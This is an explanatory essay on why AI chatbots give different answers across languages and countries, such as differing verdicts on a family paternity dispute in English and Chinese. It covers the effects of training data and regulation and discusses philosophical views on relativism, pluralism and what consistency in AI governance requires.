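# Cultural variation in AI behaviour and the consistency of governance and accountability

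## What it means for an AI system to behave differently across cultures

A small number of companies build the AI chatbots that people use in most of the world's countries and languages. The same chatbot often gives different answers to people in different places, or to the same question in different languages. Companies intend some of these differences, such as citing the law of the user's own country, but others are unplanned. Both kinds matter for governance because rules, audits and complaints procedures are usually designed on the assumption that a system treats similar cases alike.

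*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes an AI model that judged the same family dispute differently in English and Chinese. A man's girlfriend of only six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant. His wealthy parents refuse to give any financial support unless she first takes a paternity test. The model sided against the parents when given the story in English, but with them when given a standard Chinese translation. Its English answer emphasised equality, and its Chinese answer emphasised loyalty.

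This difference could be respect for local norms or a defect. Perhaps Chinese readers give family loyalty more weight, and the model's answer fits its likely readers. If so, the difference is a *cultural adaptation*, meaning that it exists because the norms or circumstances of the people concerned differ. But the story gives no sign that the family has moved to China. If only the language of the question changed, and language is no reason to judge these parents differently, the difference is an *arbitrary inconsistency*, meaning that a system behaves differently between cases and no one can give a relevant difference between them.

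Li and colleagues point out that bilingual people also judge moral dilemmas differently in their two languages. They say that whether the shift is a problem depends on what one wants from the system, but they insist that users and the organisations serving them should know about it. An auditor, who checks a system on behalf of a regulator or the public, also needs to know whether the system is adapting properly or the difference is arbitrary, because the two call for opposite remedies. Forcing a single answer would damage a system that was adapting properly. Leaving an arbitrary difference alone would mean that two people with the same problem get opposite advice without finding out. An auditor who tests only in English will not discover the difference at all.

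### Models, providers, deployers and users

A language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. No programmer writes its answers in advance or gives it a rule about paternity tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes how developers make one. In *pre-training*, they run an enormous collection of text through the program, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of internal connections until it predicts the text well. In *post-training*, they refine the program, and may train it further on chosen examples or have people judge its answers and reward the kind those people prefer.

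The model's verdict on the parents comes from all those connection strengths at once, so auditors have no line of code to inspect. They mostly have to ask the model questions and compare its answers.

A *model*, such as GPT-5, is also only one part of what people use. ChatGPT is a *system* that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A system may also include a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. The *provider* is the organisation that develops a model and makes it available. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an AI system to use, often with its own instructions or changes. A bank that runs its customer-service chatbot on another company's model is a deployer, and the customer typing into it is a user. One company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

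### Culture and norms

Researchers who study culture in language models have mostly avoided defining it. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers and found no explicit definition in any of them. Researchers who described culture at all usually gave some version of "the way of life of a group of people that distinguishes it from other groups". That is adequate as a working definition, but the survey's authors also point out that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, through religion, region, class, profession and politics, and that which of them matters depends on the situation.

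Researchers usually measure something simpler that stands in for culture. According to *CultureMINE* (2026), a later survey, 72.8 per cent of papers use language as the main stand-in and another 22.2 per cent use a country or region. Both are convenient but crude, since Arabic is the language of many countries and India has many languages. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating such stand-ins as partial indicators of a culture, which seems right. For example, a difference between a model's English and Chinese answers is a difference between languages, and showing that it is also a difference between cultures takes further argument.

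*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines *norm* precisely, using two other terms. A *sanction* is anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. A norm exists where people in a large group, including strangers, conventionally approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People notice at once when someone stands too close or too far away, but they could not state the rule.

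This definition implies that norms belong to communities, whose members need not share a language or nationality. It also implies that a company can copy explicit norms into a system's instructions but not implicit ones, which have no text to copy. A system that gets the implicit norms right will have learned them from examples, along with whatever else those examples contained.

### Four things that can vary

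Suppose the son in the story asks a chatbot for advice, once from Belgium and once from China. The answers could differ in *language and tone*, with one in Dutch and the other in Chinese, and one may speak of the parents with more deference. They could differ in *facts about local law and custom*, such as when a court may order a paternity test or what an unmarried father owes. They could differ in *evaluative judgements*, especially about whether the parents are being fair. They could also differ in *what the system will do*. It might draft an angry letter to the parents in one case and decline in the other.

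Hardly anyone objects when an AI system changes its language between countries, and its answers about local law have to change to be correct. The serious disagreement is about whether its judgements and refusals should vary too. These categories can overlap. For example, any plain answer about who owns a disputed island favours one side, even though the question appears to be about legal fact. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Türkiye when asked in Turkish, and readers may have taken either answer as fact.

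The four also diverge when researchers measure them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports tests of models that handle images as well as text. In these tests, 15.98 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts framed the subject in line with the Chinese state's position, compared with 5.85 per cent of answers to English prompts. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, at 3.38 per cent compared with 4.87 per cent in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were more forthcoming in Chinese.

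### How the variation gets in

Differences in behaviour arise at several stages, from the first training text to the output the user sees, and at each stage it is worth asking who, if anyone, chose the result.

One source of these differences is the training text. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* explains the split over the Aegean this way: a question in Turkish probably draws more heavily on what the model learned from Turkish documents, which more often support the Turkish position. However, the text available in a language is not a reliable sample of what its speakers think. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for passages that closely match news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million such documents, which is 1.64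 per cent of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24 per cent in some cases. The overall share can be higher in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at up to 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur.

Waight and colleagues tested whether state-scripted news changes what models produce by using it to further train a model that had seen little Chinese text. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers also compared commercial models across the languages of 37 countries and found more favourable portrayals of governments that control their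 media more tightly. They acknowledge that this comparison shows only a correlation, but the training experiment makes their explanation much more plausible.

The pattern persists in recent models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements) to 100 (full agreement with the pro-Russian ones), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but to very different degrees. The differences roughly follow public opinion and foreign policy in the countries where people speak each language. Chupilkin suspects that wartime messaging in the training text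 explains the differences, but did not trace any such messaging in that text.

No provider chose these differences. Governments decided what their newspapers would print, but Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on AI models has so far been unintentional. This matters for respecting local norms, because what a model has learned as a language community's outlook may partly be that of its government.

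The text a model learns from might still carry something worth respecting. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) complains that researchers keep using culture as an explanation when it is "a label for the phenomenon that needs explaining". The paper tests a more specific idea, that languages carry traces of the institutions their speakers live under. For example, tax evasion is plainly wrong where taxes pay for public services and the authorities enforce the law reliably, but many people may see it as a reasonable response where officials routinely steal the revenue. A model that was more lenient about evasion under corrupt officials might be responding to a relevant difference.

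The evidence for this is thin. Across six models and nine languages, moral ratings diverged no more than usual when a scenario openly named the institutional problem, but diverged more than for ordinary personal dilemmas when the problem was implicit. However, the main planned comparison, between implicit and openly stated problems, was not statistically significant, and the divergence tracked the quality of real institutions only once Powdthavee set Chinese aside as an exception. Language also doesn't always match the institutions a person lives under. A Bengali speaker in London pays British taxes, so even if the Bengali language does reflect weak institutions, they are not the ones she deals with.

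Preference training, by contrast, rewards the model for giving answers that human raters like. The provider chooses the raters and writes their guidelines, but neither the provider nor the raters need to decide how a Danish verdict should differ from a Hindi one. This stage may reduce variation. Powdthavee suggests that words such as "bribe" trigger a trained response that is much the same in every language, which would explain why the openly stated scenarios showed so little divergence. If so, it matters a great deal whose values the response reflects. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that models' values resemble those of English-speaking and Protestant European societies, and that this Western slant largely persists when people prompt the models in Mandarin. Those studies measured finished models, so they cannot show how much of the slant comes from the raters and how much from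 the training text.

Instructions are easier to trace, because somebody wrote them. A provider can attach standing instructions to a model, and a deployer can add its own. A bank, for example, might tell its chatbot not to recommend interest-bearing products to customers who want Islamic finance. When a provider or deployer deliberately changes a general system to fit a country, language or community, this is usually called *localisation*. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) permits changes of language or tone but not of the substance or balance of facts. Users generally cannot see such instructions, so they cannot tell a bank's policy from the model's own tendencies. Instructions also complicate the paternity case. In their experiments, Li and colleagues told models to think as a native speaker of English or of Chinese, which may have cued the models to answer as a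 member of a culture.

An AI system may also behave differently depending on the information it has about the user. People mention their religion, town or politics, and some chatbots retain these details between conversations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. The user supplied the information and the provider allowed the system to use it, but neither necessarily wanted the verdict to depend on it. Someone who mentions being Catholic while asking about a paternity test may want Catholic advice, or may have mentioned it only as background.

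Governments can also require variation by law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that the state considers subversive, and many providers must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused 60 per cent and about 36 per cent of them respectively, while no model from outside China refused more than 3 per cent. The language of the question also made a difference, but a much smaller one than the model's country of origin. The gap narrowed considerably on less sensitive topics, as one would expect if regulation were the cause, though Pan and Xu caution that an observational study cannot prove that it is.

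Here the state decides what is off limits, and the company decides how to comply, either by filtering the finished system or by retraining it. It is unclear whether the result has anything to do with culture. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist, a false description that no community's norms call for.

Finally, a country or region may have models of its own. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models in late 2024, including Jais from the United Arab Emirates, YandexGPT and GigaChat from Russia, and Teuken, which a German project designed to reflect European values. Each model described 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then rated in a fresh conversation how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with both the language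 of the prompt and the model's region of origin. Some of the regional variation is deliberate, as with Teuken, and some comes from local training text and law. Buyl and colleagues studied the models from outside and could not separate the two.

Jais and Claude come from different providers, so they can disagree without either being inconsistent, just as two newspapers can disagree about a politician. The paternity case is different for governance because one provider's model gives two verdicts on one family, and that provider can be asked to explain the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most countries will adapt somebody else's model rather than build their own.

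### An apparent dilemma

If a regulator learned of the two verdicts on the paternity test and ordered the provider to give the same one everywhere, someone would have to choose which. If the provider kept the verdict its model already favours, that verdict would probably be closer to Western norms than to most others, and people elsewhere would receive it as though it were the right answer. Adilazuarda and colleagues report a worry that models biased towards a dominant culture will make the world's cultures more alike. Leibo and colleagues go further and doubt the project of aligning AI with a shared set of human values, since it may end in one group imposing its values on the rest.

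If the regulator lets the verdicts differ, there seems to be no single standard left to enforce. When the girlfriend complains about the Chinese answer, the provider can reply that it suits Chinese norms, and it can tell the parents that the English answer suits English ones. Neither complaint can succeed, because almost any answer can pass as somebody's local norm, even one that came from a state newspaper or an accident of training.

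Uniform behaviour by an AI system imposes one culture's norms on everyone, but behaviour that varies across cultures can still follow a single standard to which a regulator can hold the provider. For example, a rule that a chatbot must state the law of the user's own country requires a different answer in every country, and an auditor could easily enforce it. It is harder to say whether moral verdicts can work the same way, because people disagree about both the verdict in a particular case and the rule that should decide it.

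## What relativism and pluralism imply for a common standard

If the girlfriend in the paternity case complained, the provider might answer that morality is relative to culture, so there is no single standard that its two verdicts could violate. Most philosophers would first ask what the provider meant, because people use "relativism" for at least three claims, and someone can consistently accept one of them and reject the others.

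### Three claims under one name

*Descriptive relativism* is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) also requires that the disagreements matter much more than any agreements. Anthropologists could in principle refute the claim through fieldwork.

*Metaethical relativism* is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's standards. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but it is neither true nor false independently of any group's standards. Opponents, usually called objectivists or universalists, hold that at least some moral judgements are true for everyone.

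*Normative relativism* is the view that people should not judge or interfere with those who live by other moral standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* traces it to anthropologists reacting against the colonial habit of measuring every society by European standards.

Descriptive relativism does not entail metaethical relativism. People hold very different views about how human beings came to exist, but we don't infer from this that no view is correct. Even if reason could never settle moral disagreements, metaethical relativism would not follow, because one could conclude instead that nobody knows the moral truth or that there isn't any. Ancient Greek philosophers knew about moral diversity, and most of those who gave up on objective morality became sceptics rather than relativists.

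Metaethical relativism does not entail normative relativism. "People ought to be tolerant" is itself a moral judgement. If moral judgements are true only relative to a society's standards, this one may be true in tolerant societies and false in intolerant ones. The philosopher Bernard Williams called inferring tolerance from relativity "vulgar relativism".

### How deep the disagreement goes

Herodotus tells a story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what it would take for them to eat their dead fathers' bodies, as a people called the Callatiae did. They said nothing could make them do it. Darius then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as the Greeks did, and they were horrified. Herodotus concluded that custom rules everything. But one could equally conclude that both peoples thought they owed their fathers respect, and differed only about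 how to show it.

Many striking moral differences are smaller than they look, because one principle can support different verdicts in different circumstances. Tilley (2000), who argues against metaethical relativism in *Cultural Relativism*, imagines nomads who painlessly kill people too old to walk. The group must keep moving to find food, and the only alternative is to leave the old to starve. The killing may be right for the nomads and wrong for people who live in towns, but a single principle about preventing suffering could explain both verdicts. Relativists can accept this. Harman (1978), who defends relativism in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, agrees that people who drive on the left in England and on the right in France may be following one principle, to drive where law and custom direct. Other differences come from beliefs about facts. If a society condemns homosexuality because its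 members believe God will punish it with damnation, part of their disagreement with more tolerant societies is about what happens after death.

Donald Davidson argued that there is a limit to how much people can disagree. To translate another people's words, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. If they seemed to disagree with us about every feature of trees, we would suspect that we had mistranslated "tree", and Davidson thought the same holds for "wrong". His critics reply that people differ enormously about what is amusing without anyone suspecting a mistranslation, and that "wrong" may be more like "amusing" than like "tree".

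The most relevant test of descriptive relativism concerns information technology. Information ethics is the study of how people ought to produce, use and share information, and most of it was written in the West. In *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?*, Brey (2007) asked whether it is valid only there. He looked at three values and proposed three kinds of evidence that other cultures share them: similar concepts, laws and written rules that embody similar principles, and people behaving as though they hold the value, such as by disapproving of those who violate it.

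Drawing on studies of Japan, China and Thailand, Brey concluded that all three cultures distinguish public from private, but that none traditionally recognised an individual right to privacy. Traditional Japanese had no word for privacy, and an older word for "private" also suggests something partial and selfish. Japanese customs nevertheless restrict access to information, places and objects in ways that look like respect for privacy. The nearest Chinese word, *yinsi*, meant a shameful secret and has only recently widened to cover personal information in general. Thais borrowed the English word about a century ago and used it for the sphere in which one may dress casually. Thailand introduced privacy legislation in 1997, but it had little effect.

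On intellectual property, he considered only China, which first allowed private ownership of the means of production in 1988 and in 2007 was still struggling with the idea that someone could own a design or a song. On freedom of information, he again used China, whose 1982 constitution includes freedom of speech and of the press. The state kept censoring anyway, most visibly through the internet filter known abroad as the Great Firewall.

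Brey explained these findings with a distinction from the philosopher David Wong. *Rights-centred* moralities, which dominate in the modern West, start from individual freedom. *Virtue-centred* moralities start from the good of the community and give each member duties towards it. A right to withhold information from one's neighbours is hard to justify in a virtue-centred morality, because one would have to show that it serves the community.

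This evidence does not fully support Brey's conclusion that descriptive relativism is true of information ethics, though he calls his assessment preliminary. The case on intellectual property relies heavily on the remarks of one journalist. The case on freedom of information is almost entirely about the conduct of the Chinese state. The Great Firewall is poor evidence of what Chinese people value, because a government that has to block foreign websites presumably has citizens who want to read them. The evidence on privacy is better, but it also shows concepts and laws changing within a few decades. Societies do still seem to rank individual and collective goods differently, which is enough to begin the philosophical argument.

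### From disagreement to relative truth

The simplest argument for metaethical relativism, the *argument from diversity*, is that different cultures have different moral standards, so no moral standard is valid for everyone. Brey objects that this derives a conclusion about what ought to be from a premise about what is. Tilley argues that fieldwork can show which judgements a culture accepts, but not which are valid.

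We should expect a good deal of moral disagreement between societies even if some principles hold for everyone, because moral questions are complicated and stir up biases and emotions that culture helps to shape. This weakens a more careful argument for relativism, which holds that relativism best explains moral diversity because societies would otherwise have converged on the moral truth by now. It is also unclear what relativism would explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Brazilians love football and Mongolians love horse racing, and that nobody would explain this by the lack of one objectively superior sport.

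The *argument from functional necessity* holds that some moral beliefs are so central to a society that it would fall apart without them, and that those beliefs are therefore true for that society, though perhaps not for others. Brey replies that this would vindicate the central beliefs of a fascist society. If a society depends on something unethical, perhaps it ought to change. The factual premise is also open to doubt. The southern United States once regarded slavery as indispensable, and the country survived abolition, although it took a civil war.

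Brey finds a much stronger argument in the work of Wong and Gilbert Harman. In outline, it goes as follows.

1. Cultures differ deeply in their moral beliefs.
2. People's reasons for these beliefs show that the beliefs belong to strategies for realising related but different conceptions of the good.
3. Nobody can give a good argument that one of these conceptions is significantly better than all the others.
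4. The best explanation is therefore that the beliefs are different but roughly equally valid strategies for attaining the good.

The third premise matters much more here than diversity does, and to answer it, objectivists would need to produce the argument that relativists say is missing.

Some objectivists accept the challenge. They argue that a conception of the good may rest on factual or logical mistakes, or clash with intuitions that its holders share with everyone else. For example, someone who believes that physical pleasure is the highest good might give up the belief after noticing that other things matter at least as much to him. More ambitiously, followers of Kant try to derive morality from the requirements of practical reason, and followers of Aristotle from human nature. Relativists reply that philosophers have found it no easier to agree about Kant and Aristotle than cultures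 have to agree about morality.

Moral disagreement does persist, but this alone does not establish relativism. Philosophers also disagree about whether relativism is correct, so if persistent disagreement showed that a question had no objective answer, that question would have none either. Relativists can respond that reason might settle disputes about the nature of morality even though it cannot settle disputes within morality. That may be right, but they would need a separate argument for it.

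Harman's 1978 paper defends "normative moral relativism", a thesis about which moral demands apply to whom. The name is confusing, because the thesis is not that we should refrain from judging or interfering. Harman claims that in some cases one person, A, is subject to a moral demand D, while another person, B, is subject to some moral demands but not to D, and no further moral demand on both of them explains the difference, given their situations. Driving on the left is not such a case, because the demand to follow the local rule of the road applies to both people and explains why only one of them must drive on the left.

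Harman argues for this from two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or would accept it but for ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect. The second is that people with none of these problems can accept different demands "all the way down". His examples are middle-class Americans, who accept a strong demand not to make animals suffer needlessly, and the Hopi of Arizona, who by one philosopher's account did not. He also discusses professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain. He thinks the moral demand not to kill does not apply to them if they have made no mistake of fact or reasoning.

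Many readers will take the criminals as a reason to reject the first assumption. Philosophers called *externalists* reject it on principle, holding that the killer has a reason not to kill whether or not it could ever move him. Harman replies that they have invented a second sense of "reason" to escape the argument. On Harman's view, the demands on a person depend on what that person could rationally accept. Nationality is at best a rough guide to this, since the criminals are Americans too. His argument therefore gives little help to a provider whose model changes its verdict with the language of the question.

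### Criticism without proof

Brey argues that rational criticism is possible even if the third premise is right and no one can show that one conception of the good is best. If moral beliefs are strategies, as relativists hold, they can be bad strategies. For example, someone may defend internet censorship because it keeps society stable and orderly. If censorship in fact breeds resentment and resistance, that defence fails even for people who value order above everything else.

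Critics already argue that both Western individualism and virtue-centred societies fail at their own aims. They say that Western individualism aims at the well-being of individuals but leaves many of them lonely and depressed, and that virtue-centred societies aim at the common good but damage it because strong state control leads to corruption. Such criticism can persuade people to change parts of their morality, but Brey doubts that it will always move them from their core beliefs, however open-minded they are. He therefore holds that cultures can criticise each other with good reasons, though these reasons may never prove that one moral system is the best.

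He thinks it follows that people who want another culture to adopt a value must thoroughly understand that culture's moral system, including the conception of the good that it serves. They must also have strong arguments, either that the new value would help to bring about that good or that the conception of the good is itself flawed. A company that wanted Thai users to have stricter privacy settings, for example, could not simply cite a right to privacy. It might argue from the common good that leaked personal data sets families and neighbours against each other. Or it might make the harder case that an ethic of the common good gives individuals too little protection.

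This demand seems reasonable, but Brey had in mind people who know they are proposing something. A language model whose answers favour equality over family loyalty promotes a value in every country where people use it, and quite possibly nobody at the company has noticed. To meet the demand, a provider would first have to find out what its model promotes. The demand also assumes that each culture has one moral system, and doesn't specify whose version of it the outsider must understand.

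The computer ethicist James Moor opposed relativism more strongly. In *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* (1998), he considered the view that local customs and laws determine what is right, and wrote that it makes computer ethics "impossible". One difficulty is that information on the web crosses borders, so when customs conflict, it is unclear whether to apply those of the place where a page originates, where someone reads it, or which it passes through. Another is that new technology creates what he called *policy vacuums*, in which no culture has a custom to apply. For example, few societies probably have a settled custom about what a machine may tell a son about his parents.

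These difficulties show that a relativism of local custom gives no answer in the cases where computer ethics most needs one, though they do not show that relativism is false. Moor instead begins with *core values* that he thinks no culture can wholly disregard and survive: life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security. Cultures express these values in many ways, but it does not follow that any way is acceptable, just as a travel agent can send someone from Boston to Madrid by many routes but not via the North Star. Moor calls this mistaken inference the Many/Any Fallacy.

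To show how core values can guide policy, Moor compared six things a website might do with a visitor's computer. Wiping the hard disk and secretly copying information from it are clearly unacceptable. Leaving a cookie, a small record of the visitor's preferences, is better if the site tells the visitor, and better still if the visitor can refuse. People might rank some policies differently, often because they disagree about facts such as how many visitors would misunderstand the choice, but nobody who takes other people's interests seriously would defend the first two.

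Moor's approach depends heavily on the qualification about other people's interests. He admits that the worst villain holds the core values on his own behalf. Ethics also requires respecting the core values of others, a moral premise that a relativist can question. Core values also leave many conflicts unresolved. In the paternity dispute, the girlfriend cares about security and the parents care about their resources, and both are core values. Moor's approach would rule out advice to threaten or defraud the parents, but it might allow both the English and Chinese verdicts.

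### Mixed positions and value pluralism

Several philosophers have tried to combine a universal standard with room for variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wong's later *pluralistic relativism* as perhaps the most sophisticated form of relativism so far. Wong holds that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature and the purposes of morality limit what a true one can be. In his view, morality exists to promote cooperation and to help individuals flourish. Since most people are somewhat self-interested and still have to cooperate, any adequate morality will include some principle of returning good for good. Within these limits, two true moralities may share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently. Wong thinks this explains what he calls *moral ambivalence*, in which we disagree with someone, see that they are being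 reasonable, and become less sure that we alone are right.

David Copp's theory is also partly relativist. It holds that an act is wrong relative to a society if the society's justified moral code forbids it, and that a code is justified if the society would be rationally required to choose it. That choice depends partly on the society's values, which differ from place to place, and partly on its basic needs. Copp thinks that all societies have the same basic needs, such as maintaining their population and their system of cooperation across generations, and that these needs outweigh values. Justified codes should therefore be quite similar, and all of them will promote people's survival, self-respect and friendships. If needs matter less than Copp supposes, the codes could differ much more.

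Wong and Copp offer a minimum standard that every moral code must meet. Their theories help less above that minimum, where the usual problems of relativism return. For example, it is unclear what to say to a person who dissents from the local code, or who belongs to two groups whose codes conflict.

*Value pluralism*, which people often confuse with relativism, is the claim that there are several real values that can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, gave the examples of justice and mercy, and of liberty and equality. A judge who shows more mercy may have to give up some justice, and there is no common unit for measuring one against the other.

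Berlin rejected the label "relativist" with good reason. A metaethical relativist holds that whether mercy matters depends on the standards of one's group. Berlin held that mercy and justice are both objective values, and that they can conflict within one culture or one person's conscience. A pluralist can therefore tell a society with no place for mercy that it is missing something of value, whereas a relativist can say this only by appeal to standards that the society may not share.

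Objectivists ask why, if liberty and equality are both objectively good, one could not be better in a given case, even if we find it hard to know which. Others suspect that Berlin concedes too much. If reason cannot settle conflicts between values, then people who settle them differently are equally right, which sounds like relativism. His concession is limited, though. Two societies that strike different balances between liberty and equality may both be reasonable, but it does not follow that a society that gives no weight to liberty is reasonable. That inference commits Moor's Many/Any Fallacy.

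The paper *Positive Alignment* (2026) applies pluralism to the design of AI that supports human flourishing. It warns that a system built on a single moral doctrine would spread one culture's dominance around the world, but denies that pluralism leads to "absolute moral relativism". It proposes anchoring AI to values that embrace liberty and pluralism, or at least do not preclude them. It also acknowledges that some traditions rank such values below collective stability, so designers cannot avoid taking sides. Designers therefore owe those traditions the kind of argument that Brey describes.

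A pluralist could accept either verdict on the paternity test, since equality and family loyalty both matter. But pluralism gives no reason why equality should take priority when the question is in English and loyalty when it is in Chinese. If both values are real, both are relevant in either language, and a good answer would presumably mention both.

### Does relativism create a duty to adapt?

The claim that moral truth is relative to culture does not by itself imply that AI providers ought to make their systems follow the norms of each culture. That conclusion also requires that providers have a duty to follow local norms. Writing as a relativist in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman (2015) points out that relativists cannot invoke a universal obligation to conform to local mores, because they deny that there are universal obligations. For a relativist, the duty binds at most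 those providers whose own moral standards include it.

Relativists also disagree about whose standards count. *Appraiser relativists* hold that a moral judgement is true or false by the standards of the person who makes it. *Agent relativists* use the standards of the person whose conduct is being judged. Suppose the parents live in China, the provider is Californian, and we treat the provider as the one making the judgement. For an appraiser relativist, the provider judges correctly when it applies Californian standards to the parents, and it has no reason to adapt. For an agent relativist, the parents' standards decide the matter, even if the person asking is a Belgian writing in Dutch. Neither view makes the verdict depend on the language of the question.

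Even where local standards count, they may not support what most local people believe. Tilley imagines a culture that burns every first-born child at the age of two because its members think this is the only way to reduce plagues. One member studies disease and discovers that the burning does not reduce them. The culture's norm still requires the practice, although its own reasons no longer support it. Many relativists would agree that the practice is now wrong there, because they tie moral truth to what a society's fundamental standards imply, not to majority opinion. A model that repeats the most common opinion in a language's training text could therefore be wrong about local morality even if metaethical relativism is correct.

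People often defend adaptation as tolerance, on the grounds that we cannot impose our morality on other cultures. Tilley points out that "impose" is ambiguous. It can mean *projecting* our morality, which is concluding that a judgement is valid for others because it is valid for us, or *coercing* others, which is forcing them to comply with our demands. Relativism rules out projection but implies nothing about coercion. The Crimean Tatars, who raided Russia for slaves every year in the seventeenth century, could have accepted that "raiding for slaves is right" was valid for Tatars and not for Russians, and gone on raiding.

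Wong once tried to get from metaethical relativism to non-interference by adding a *justification principle*, roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose that a right to free speech is valid in our society, and that another society restricts its press for the good of the community. Any case for interfering would rest on values that have authority for us but not for them. We could not justify the interference to them, so under this principle we should not interfere.

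But the justification principle is already a principle of tolerance, and relativism only widens the range of cases it covers. Wong took it from Kant, who was not a relativist. The principle also gives a reason for tolerance only to people who accept it, so a society that rejects it can be both relativist and intolerant. More recently, Wong has argued that every adequate morality must include *accommodation*, a commitment to live peacefully with people we disagree with and to learn from them. This argument is better, but it depends on the universal part of his theory, which describes what all moralities need. Universalists can also be tolerant without relying on relativism, because they can consistently think that a practice is wrong everywhere and that interfering with it would do more harm than good.

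Some psychological studies find that people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant. That may be a point in relativism's favour, but it doesn't show that relativism gives them a reason to be tolerant.

Finally, even if providers did have a duty to be tolerant, it would not require adaptation. Tolerating the parents means letting them act on their own judgement, and a chatbot that calls their demand unfair does not stop them from making it. Normative relativism also forbids judging people who live by other standards, but a system that obeyed this rule would decline to judge the parents at all rather than switch to the verdict it expects Chinese readers to prefer.

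### Does relativism rule out accountability?

A second inference is that nobody can hold a worldwide provider to account, because doing so requires a standard and no standard is valid for every culture. This depends on the further premise that the standard must be valid for everyone, which there is no obvious reason to believe. A user with a complaint needs a standard that applies to this provider, and metaethical relativists do not deny that there are such standards. Unlike people who think that no moral judgement is valid for anyone, they hold that moral judgements can be valid for particular groups.

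Harman's relativism allows two kinds of standard, legal and moral. Legal demands, he notes, apply to anyone in a given area who meets certain conditions, even without a compelling reason to comply. A regulator can therefore enforce a law against a provider without first showing that the law expresses a universal moral truth. Moral demands apply to those who accept them. If OpenAI accepts its own rule that localisation must not change the substance of facts, for example, its critics can hold it to that rule, whatever else they disagree about. For Harman, accepting a demand means intending to act on it, so a company that published such a rule insincerely might escape the moral demand, though not necessarily a legal one.

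Relativism causes more trouble when the critic and the provider share no relevant standard. Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to judge people by a morality they do not accept. On that view, if a Chinese provider really does not accept a demand for free speech, foreign critics' condemnation of its censorship may not properly apply to it. They could still criticise the provider of the Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, because that provider presumably accepts that statements of fact should be true.

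Velleman argues that communities construct their own lists of possible actions, so two moralities may not share enough common ground even to disagree. Asking for a paternity test, for example, may be an insult in one community and a routine precaution in another. An auditor who compared verdicts from the two might be comparing answers to different questions. This is a serious worry about comparisons between communities, but it is a weak defence of the model in the paternity case, because both versions of the story concern the same parents, and translating it does not move them to another community.

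Some of the reluctance to hold people from other cultures to account has nothing to do with relativism. Tilley asks us to imagine an isolated people who have practised human sacrifice for ages, believe that heaven commands it, and have never had occasion to question it. We are right to hesitate to blame them, because blame requires that they believed the practice was wrong or had information that should have led them to believe it. But we can still judge that the practice is wrong. The same distinction applies to companies. An unexplained difference between a model's English and Chinese verdicts can be a defect even if nobody at the company knew about it. Once researchers have reported the difference, the company can no longer plead ignorance.

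## What consistency requires when circumstances differ

Consistency in an AI system can mean any of three things. *Consistency of output* means giving the same answer everywhere. *Consistency of rule* means following the same rule everywhere, even where it leads to different answers. *Consistency of justification* allows the rules to differ from place to place, but whoever sets them must be able to defend each one, by the same standard, to the people it affects.

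Suppose a company runs schools in two countries, and forbids teachers to accept presents in one but allows small presents in the other. The rules differ, and so do teachers' responses to parents who offer presents. But the company's justification is the same if it based each rule on what parents in that country would consider a bribe.

Consistency of output is the only kind of consistency that rules out cultural adaptation, and it is a poor ideal on its own. A chatbot that told everyone in danger to ring 999 would be consistent, but its advice would be useless in most of the world, where the emergency number is different.

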